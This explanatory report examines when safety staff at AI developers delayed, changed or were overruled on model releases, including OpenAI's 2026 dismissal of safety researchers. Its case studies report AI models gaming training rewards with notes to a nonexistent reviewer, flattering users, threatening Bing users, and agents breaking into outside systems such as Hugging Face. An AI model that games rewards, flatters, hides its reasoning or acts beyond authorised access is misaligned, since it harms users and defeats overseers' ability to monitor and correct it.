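Even without the commitment, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay its next model by about six weeks to work on safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a postponed release, while *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training and postponed some product launches. The decision came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community, according to *Anthropic hits pause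 on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), and Anthropic's shares rose on the news. A six-week delay is far easier to sustain than the open-ended pause that Anthropic promised in 2023, but it shows that a leading developer can slow down on its own without its share price falling.

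## When have safety staff changed or delayed a release?

Safety staff have changed several releases at leading developers, usually by adding safeguards or limiting who can use a model. They have also interrupted training. They have rarely stopped a model altogether, and no developer has published a policy that lets a safety team do so against the wishes of top executives.

### Who can stop a model?

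The Future of Life Institute compared the decision rules of the five companies in its Index that have a safety framework:

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, with the officer's approval | Board and trust, but a veto is clear in only one situation |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Board's Safety and Security Committee |
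| Google DeepMind | No named body | An unnamed "governance function" | Nobody named |
| Meta | Research, product and review teams | Chief AI Officer | Board oversees, but its power over releases is unclear |
| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

OpenAI has the clearest rules. Testers send the Safety Advisory Group one report on what a model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. The group then makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and the board committee can reverse their decision. Safety staff who lose an argument with executives can therefore turn to the board, but they need directors willing to overrule those executives.

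It is less clear who now does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might approve the response to a dangerous capability. The current version refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Presumably somebody at Google can stop a release, but outsiders can't tell who, or whether that person answers to the executives who want to launch. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer both oversees the safety tests and approves the launch. xAI names no decision-maker and argues that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies.

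Anthropic gives the most explicit role to one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to train or release models, reviews major contracts and receives reports of staff breaking the company's scaling policy. The chief executive makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, so the officer can be a senior executive with other responsibilities.

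The two executives then send their decision and the risk report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to choose some of its directors and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it, and the Institute couldn't establish whether they can veto it. Both must approve the risk report if Anthropic goes ahead largely because its competitors are just as dangerous. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe.

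### How to judge a case

These rules show who could stop a release, but not who has done so. Five questions help to separate the influence of safety staff from everything else that can delay a model:

1. What did staff find? A test result is better evidence of their influence than a general appeal to caution.
2. Who decided? If executives made the decision, it matters whether staff asked for it.
3. What changed? It could be the model, its safeguards, the people allowed to use it, or only the date.
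4. How much time did it cost? A company that gives up months is paying more for safety than one that adds a filter in time for the planned launch.
5. Would it have happened anyway? The product may have been unfinished or too expensive to run, or a government may have stepped in.

The fifth question matters most and is the hardest to answer, because nobody can rerun the launch without the safety staff. The last column of this table is therefore a judgement:

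| Case | What changed | Time | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI released it in stages | Nine months | Research and policy staff |
| First Claude, 2022 | Anthropic held it back | Less than a year | Founders' strategy |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stronger filters and security | No known delay | Staff tests and a written rule |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | More testing | About three weeks | Safety review, perhaps with commercial reasons |
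| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access for selected partners only | About two months until a safeguarded successor | Test results, through executives |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew it | At least a week | US government |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Stronger safeguards and limited access | Several weeks | Test results and a written rule, after a break-in |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Later start to training | At least six weeks | Executives, with an unknown role for staff |

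### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-generating model called GPT-2 but released only its smallest version, citing dangers such as fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. During those months OpenAI's staff studied possible misuse with outside researchers. They reported no strong evidence of misuse by the time of the full release.

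OpenAI almost certainly wouldn't have delayed the full release of GPT-2 by nine months without staff who worried about misuse. Researchers normally published their models in full at the time, and no government had asked OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI was then a small research organisation whose researchers and leaders worked closely together, and GPT-2 wasn't a product, so waiting cost it very little revenue.

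Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. The public version came out in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. Anthropic waited mainly because it was concerned that an early release would speed up competition between developers, rather than because staff had reported a dangerous test result.

Anthropic's founders made this decision, and several of them had been safety researchers. It is evidence of what people with that background may do when they run a company, but little evidence of whether employees can persuade reluctant executives. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, since Anthropic was about a year old and had to build a product and find customers.

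### Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight model

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. In one of the trials in the model's system card, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, so it added filters and tighter security as a precaution.

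Nothing public suggests that this postponed the launch, and staff had started building the filters in advance. Even an unexpected result wouldn't necessarily have caused a delay, because the policy at the time let Anthropic use interim measures if it couldn't put the full safeguards in place immediately.

Still, this is a good example of safety staff changing a release. They ran a test, a written rule linked the result to a safeguard, and customers received a different product. No law required the filters, and most competitors had nothing similar, so Anthropic probably wouldn't have added them by that date without its safety staff and policy.

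OpenAI's case from the same summer is harder to judge. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 because of an unexpected research result. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again for more safety tests. The model came out on 5 August as gpt-oss.

OpenAI's researchers had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could do with it. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "High" threshold. It makes sense to finish such a test before publishing a model's weights, but it isn't clear how much of it took place during the three extra weeks, or whether safety staff had asked for the delay. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want more time, because the Chinese company Moonshot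 released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day of the second postponement.

### Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute. It could also write working attacks on them without human help, for as little as $50 a run.

In early April 2026 Anthropic said it wouldn't release Mythos to the public because of these abilities, as Gizmodo noted. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software. It released a version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June.

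Testing clearly influenced this decision, since nobody could have known about the flaws without it. But executives chose the restricted release, and it may have suited them commercially. Large companies and governments could still pay for the model, the restriction brought enormous publicity, and serving fewer customers takes less computing power. The safety concern may still have been sincere, but these advantages make Mythos a weaker test of safety staff's influence than a delay that only cost the company money.

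Anthropic also made less visible changes. In February, staff were training Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. They noticed that it was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the tasks that had taught it to do this, as Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

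In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. Its developers had been creating tasks faster than reviewers could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and put them back only after fixing them.

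The security team also led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described these changes alongside the company's response to incidents in July, but Anthropic's own post dates them to April.

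This seems to give safety and security staff considerable power, and it took engineering time at Anthropic that release dates wouldn't show. But the checks were imperfect. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic later wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", so staff couldn't have delayed the models because of it.

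### The suspension of Fable 5

The Fable 5 case also shows why a delay isn't always a success for a company's safety staff. The US government reportedly tested the model before release and didn't tell Anthropic to hold it back. Researchers at Amazon then got the model to reveal flaws in some software. An independent security expert thought the findings were minor, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised them with officials, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*.

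Officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and Mythos. Anthropic argued that the findings weren't a serious concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then imposed export controls on the model with President Trump's approval. Dario Amodei objected that Anthropic couldn't keep the model available under the controls, and Lutnick reportedly replied that this was the intention.

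Fable was still unavailable a week later, but by the end of August Anthropic was again describing it as a model that customers used. The government may have been too cautious, or Anthropic not cautious enough. Anthropic had judged the model safe to release and its leaders opposed the suspension, so this delay should not be credited to its safety staff.

### OpenAI's Astra and the pauses of summer 2026

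After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. At that level, a model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than "High". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

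By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level and that its new safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several changes:

- Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests when it ran without its normal safeguards. Astra never tried.
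- Only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced hacking abilities at first.

The new monitoring also gives staff more authority during training. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activities it covers.

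The training pause is weak evidence that safety staff can act on their own warnings, because it took a public break-in to bring it about. The decision on Astra is stronger evidence, because Astra had no part in the attack and evaluators found the danger before release. Although OpenAI had loosened the framework, it still affected an important product.

Even so, the two events can't be completely separated. After July, OpenAI's leaders would have found it hard to release a model that was even better at hacking without new safeguards. The government had also recently suspended a rival's model and later restricted Sol, so OpenAI had good reason to act before officials did. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans.

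Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models after its own July incidents and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited both companies' pauses to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by AI company leaders and staff asking for a way to slow development if necessary. The companies themselves cited the incidents and, for Astra, the test results. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but hoped that next time they would come "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events".

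### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic says its latest delay was proactive. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the original passage. The release may not be delayed by as much, because the company could make up time in later stages.

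Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Johnson reported that Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

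The part safety staff played is much less clear. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and didn't describe a particular finding. Six days before the announcement, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources. Such widespread fear could easily have influenced Anthropic's leaders, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it did.

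Executives had strategic reasons too. Amodei announced the delay in an essay proposing new AI laws, and he presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as showing that it believed in those laws. Slowing down first makes a company more convincing when it asks for legal limits on its competitors. The announcement also came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). By then, bad news about the schedule could no longer reduce the amount raised.

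### Why the public record misleads

Safety staff probably change models much more often than this list suggests. If they find a problem early enough, developers fix it before anyone outside knows the launch date. Engineers may also learn what the safety team will object to and avoid it from the start, so there is no internal dispute. The public learned about the three discarded days of Mythos training six months later, in a post Anthropic wrote after its July incidents, and might never have learned about them without those incidents.

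Safety staff can look weaker than they are if the public hears about a larger share of their losses than of their wins. Suppose they win 30 disputes and lose 10, but the public hears about only 10% of the wins and half of the losses. The public then knows of three wins and five losses, so safety staff appear to win 38% of disputes when they actually win 75%.

Companies' own accounts distort the record in the other direction. They usually say "we" decided to wait, which hides whether a tester insisted on it or an executive had already chosen the date. They can also leave out inconvenient details. In mid-August 2026, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had suspended some of its own training for several weeks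 since the July incidents. The two statements may be compatible, but people who read only the first would have had little idea that Anthropic had suspended any training.

Claims about disasters that didn't happen need particular caution. OpenAI says its customer-facing safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That is reassuring about its products, but it also means OpenAI was testing its agents with weaker protection than it had available. Anthropic suspects that its work on training tasks prevented worse incidents, and it has some evidence, though this comes from an experiment it designed and ran itself. A model that it deliberately trained on 80 flawed tasks attacked simulated systems, while its released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

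Dated records would make these claims much easier to check. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that documentation recorded who raised a concern, what they asked for and who made the decision, an outside reviewer could count unannounced fixes as well as the delays that companies announce.

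## When were safety staff overruled, bypassed or dismissed?

The best-documented cases are at OpenAI. Its partner Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 on the public without review by the two companies' joint safety board. OpenAI's executives launched GPT-4o after rushed tests, and a year later released an update to it even though some testers had said the update felt wrong. The company has also fired safety staff who had objected to a product or worked closely with outsiders. It gave other reasons for firing them, which people outside the company haven't been able to check.

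### GPT-4 in Bing, 2022

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review powerful new models before either company released them to users. In late 2022, while OpenAI was still working on the safety of GPT-4, Microsoft tested an early version of the model on some users of its search engine, Bing, in India. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft ran tests in India without the board's approval. He said the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after reports that Bing was behaving strangely. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but then confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

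According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's directors also did not know about the missing approval until an employee told one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

Microsoft skipped the review in which safety staff would have reported any findings, so there were none to overrule. Bing's chatbot opened to the public in February 2023, and within days it had told some users it loved them and threatened others. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns. The review might not have caught the problem, which appeared mostly in long conversations. But the case shows a weakness in the board's authority, because Microsoft was able to release the model without the approval it formally needed.

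### GPT-4o, May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big launch after the company adopted a safety framework. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference.

Employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the tests took nine days, and that staff worked up to 20 hours a day without time to double-check their results. The results were based on incomplete data and suggested that the model was safe enough. After the launch, according to the Journal's sources, a further analysis found that the model exceeded the company's internal standard for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's minds.

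OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests told the Post that the team had finished them before the launch, but not in the best way.

It is unclear whether the release broke any rule. OpenAI's August system card rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as borderline "medium", and the framework allowed the release of medium-risk models, so more testing time might have changed the rating without changing the decision. Staff lost the argument about how carefully to test, but there is no public evidence that they asked OpenAI to cancel the launch.

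Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, often had to settle disputes like this between safety researchers and the commercial team. The pressure on testing time continued after GPT-4o. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's newest models, while one person who had tested GPT-4 remembered having six months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

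### The flattering update, April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In one example that users posted, the model praised someone for giving up their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, according to its account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Automated tests had looked good, and so had A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed the testers' impression, so it had to weigh that impression against the good test results. It later described its decision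 to launch as "the wrong call".

Part of the problem was that OpenAI had added a reward in training for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up, which people tend to give to answers they like hearing. An A/B test that measures whether users like a model has the same weakness. The New York Times later reported that users who got the update were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, which counted in its favour.

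According to the Times, the doubts came from a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, so these testers weren't safety researchers in the narrow sense. But they were right about a risk that the measurements had missed, and OpenAI changed its process as a result. It promised to build tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch even when the other numbers look good.

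### The dispute over "adult mode"

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. OpenAI then postponed the feature, widely known as adult mode, to early 2026.

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president in charge of product policy, opposed the company's plan to allow adult content. According to the Wall Street Journal, she told colleagues that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation material weren't good enough and that the company couldn't reliably keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI fired her in January 2026. KFGO reported that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague and gave that as the reason for firing her. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false". OpenAI also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

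Some evidence supported her concern about teenagers. The Journal reported in March that OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. Members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being had also objected to the plan.

Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely after concerns from staff and investors. OpenAI was cutting back on side projects at the time, so it is hard to know how much the objections mattered. Beiermeister's side of the argument had won, at least for the time being, but she had already lost her job. The public can't tell whether her position in the argument was connected to that, because the personnel complaint involved is not public.

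### The firings of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry. Wang, a programme manager, co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or release.

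Korbak and Balesni also worked on monitorability, or how easily people can spot bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Korbak had helped investigate why monitorability had declined in OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to agree on limits that would stop it from declining further.

OpenAI accused all three of breaking its rules on confidential information. It didn't identify the information in its first statement (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October it added that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt'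 firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The three gave their side on 8 October in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and in posts on X:

| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their account |
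|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting work and had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | None stated in the letter | He kept his managers informed, discussed the work with directors and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

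Korbak said OpenAI gave him the reason orally, not in writing, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni also addressed two rumours in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking information to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about a technique behind Astra and the security concerns it had raised. They wrote that they had no reason to leak it, because the article had harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. The other rumour was that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They said they couldn't respond to this because OpenAI had never raised it with them.

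OpenAI and the researchers disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while Korbak and colleagues say the investigation had no precedent and the company was developing its policies for it "in real time". Both could be true if OpenAI had a clear general ban on sharing confidential documents but had not decided what an employee was allowed to tell an outside investigator the company had invited. In that case, Korbak could have broken the general rule while doing what his job seemed to require.

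The work with METR was also politically sensitive. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI citing new reporting and research suggesting that the company may have limited the outside audit and that the break-in was broader than it had acknowledged. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to control what information left the company, since a careless disclosure could have exposed security flaws or trade secrets. It also had a reason to resent an employee who was too open with the auditors, and the facts are consistent with either motive.

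California's AI law probably wouldn't help Korbak much. It protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR as recipients. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed which employees it covers.

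OpenAI had made a similar accusation before. In April 2024 it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder. Aschenbrenner, whose account thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, said he had sent a brainstorming document on safety to three outside researchers for comments after checking it for sensitive material. He had also given directors a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal. In both years, the company treated as a breach what the researchers considered normal consultation with outside colleagues.

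### Has the firing made staff afraid to disagree?

Korbak and colleagues write that conduct that was normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next, which leaves everyone else "guessing where the line is". Wang thinks the remaining staff will conclude that raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired.

This would matter more than the loss of three people. An engineer who notices something odd in a test has to decide whether to mention it, often before knowing if it is serious. If speaking up becomes even slightly riskier for them, some engineers will wait until they are sure, and a warning may come after the launch. The effect could be strongest on the people who deal with auditors, because their job requires them to discuss sensitive information.

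The evidence of a chilling effect is thin so far. It comes from three former OpenAI employees who have an interest in how others see their dismissal, although they are presumably still in touch with former colleagues. They also say the company encouraged open disagreement until the week they left. Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had complained to Fortune of a "chilling effect" on research about AI risks, so either the culture had improved in between or people in different teams had very different experiences.

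OpenAI employees still talk to journalists, as the November Axios article about unreleased models showed. But they spoke anonymously, as people might if they didn't feel safe objecting openly at work, so the article isn't good evidence against a chilling effect either. A better test would compare the number of concerns staff raised internally before and after October. OpenAI may have those figures, but they aren't public.

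In November, OpenAI included METR among its first embedded assessors, although the three had worried in their letter that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. They had also asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable and to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives added their own request at the end of October, asking Altman to protect whistleblowers.

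### What nobody has established

Several facts would help to decide between OpenAI's account and the researchers':

- **The information.** OpenAI has not said what the three shared or opened, which policy they broke, or whether any harm resulted.
- **The decision.** Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him of his dismissal. It isn't public who ordered the investigation, who made the final decision, or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee knew beforehand.
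- **The comparison.** If other employees had shared similar material without losing their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker. If it had fired people outside the safety teams for the same thing, its explanation would look stronger.
- **The link between the three.** Talking to an auditor, negotiating with other companies and opening an executive's email are quite different acts. OpenAI says there was a pattern but has not described it.

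OpenAI may be right that employment cases need some privacy, but that privacy means it alone holds nearly all the evidence. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) points out more broadly that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. For now, it is reasonable to believe that OpenAI fired three people who were doing important safety work, and to remain unsure whether that work was the reason.

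### Wins and losses side by side

On 28 September, three days before news of the firings broke, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its safety researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Beaumont describes a delay, whereas Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company would not release the model.

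The next table combines this case with the earlier ones that involved staff, including the warnings that X's management received about Grok's images. It covers decisions about models and features, but not dismissals. "Staff" in the second column means the company acted roughly in line with staff's findings or concerns.

| Case | Who prevailed? | Did tests point to danger beforehand? | Was there a written rule or required review? | Was there a launch deadline or rival release? |
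|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Staff | No | No | None known |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Staff | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Astra, August 2026 | Staff | Yes | Yes | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Staff | Apparently | Unclear | OpenAI's own conference, the next day |
| GPT-4 in Bing, 2022 | Microsoft | No review took place | Yes | None known |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Executives | No | Yes | Google's conference, the next day |
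| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Executives | No, but testers had doubts | No | None known |
| Grok's images, 2025–26 | Management | None known | Unclear | None known |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Unclear | No, in the published results | Yes | Kimi K2, the same day |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | None known |
| Adult mode, 2026 | Unclear | Yes, in age checks | None known | OpenAI's own announced date |

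That makes four wins, four losses and three unclear cases. The wins and losses are equal only because of which cases happened to become public, so they don't show a 50% success rate. Staff and managers are known to have disagreed in some of the losses, but in most of the wins the executives may have agreed with the staff from the start.

### What separates them?

Formal authority only partly explains whether safety staff got their way. The joint board had the right to review GPT-4 before anyone used it, but Microsoft bypassed it. OpenAI's researchers had no veto over GPT-2 in 2019, yet they got a nine-month staged release. Formal authority helps only if the people who run the product can't launch without safety staff's agreement, for example because a safety officer must approve the final technical step.

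A written rule isn't enough either, since there was one in two of the four cases that safety staff won and in two of the four they lost. In the Bing case, nobody carried out the review that the rule required. In May 2024, the tests were done so quickly that they gave staff no evidence to support an objection.

The clearest difference between the wins and the losses is whether staff had a worrying test result before the decision. They had one for Opus 4 and Astra, and apparently for GPT-6.1 Astra, but as far as anyone knows they had none in the four losses. If test results made no difference, there would be a one in 14 chance that all three cases were wins. This is weak evidence, especially since the pattern was visible only after looking at the cases. But the pattern makes sense, because an executive can dismiss a feeling that something is off, as OpenAI did in April 2025, more easily than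 a measurement that crosses a threshold in the company's own policy.

If this is right, time for testing is one of the most valuable things safety staff can have, and a company can weaken them without overruling them, simply by setting the launch date first. Staff would also do worst on new kinds of risk that nobody has built a test for yet. Sycophancy was one of these until OpenAI added tests for it.

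A rival's launch date is a plausible cause of the rush in May 2024, but OpenAI doesn't always rush a release under such pressure. It postponed its open-weight model the day a Chinese competitor released a strong one. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra the evening before its own developer conference, when a new model would have been welcome.

Public pressure may matter more than having safety researchers close by. Safety staff's known losses at OpenAI date from 2022 to 2025, and their two wins, both in 2026, came within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had safety researchers throughout, so having them nearby can't by itself explain the change. But its tests had also improved by the time of the wins, and two cases are too few to show whether better testing or fear of another scandal made the difference.

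### Conflicts leak and agreements don't

Each of these cases became public because somebody left or talked, or because something went wrong in front of users. OpenAI probably would not have written a long account of its testers' doubts in April 2025 if the update had been a success. Executives may have gone ahead with many other launches despite testers' doubts, without anything bad happening. Those cases would make the executives' judgement look better, but people have little reason to report them.

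Problems that staff and managers quietly agree to fix leave little trace, so comparing companies by their known conflicts is risky. OpenAI accounts for most of the cases here, but its staff are among the most closely watched in the industry, and many of its former employees are willing to speak. Google DeepMind doesn't appear in the table. Its executives may listen to their safety researchers more often, or its researchers may simply talk to reporters less.

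## What happens when safety researchers leave, move or speak out?

If safety researchers make a company more careful, its practices should get worse after they leave, and the company they join should improve. Neither effect is easy to find. OpenAI was already rushing tests before its best-known safety researchers left in 2024, and its safety grade rose in the following year. Speaking out has had clearer effects than leaving, but mainly on staff contracts and company politics. There is little sign yet that it changes which models companies release.

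### The split that created Anthropic

In late 2020 and early 2021, a group of OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic. They were reportedly worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). The group included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy. Paul Christiano left at about the same time and started the Alignment Research Center.

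OpenAI lost much of its safety leadership when the founders of Anthropic left, but it found replacements. Jan Leike came from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead alignment research, and OpenAI later spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI was therefore still testing carefully at least two years after the founders of Anthropic left. It is hard to tell how else their departure affected its releases, because OpenAI was also turning from a research organisation with one small commercial product into the company behind ChatGPT, which would have changed its releases even if they had stayed.

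The move made more difference at Anthropic, where the researchers went, than at the company they left. Anthropic held back its first Claude model, published the first safety framework and now has the highest score in the AI Safety Index. But these researchers were running the company, so their example is some evidence of what founders with a background in safety can do, and much less of what a safety team can achieve under somebody else.

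### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

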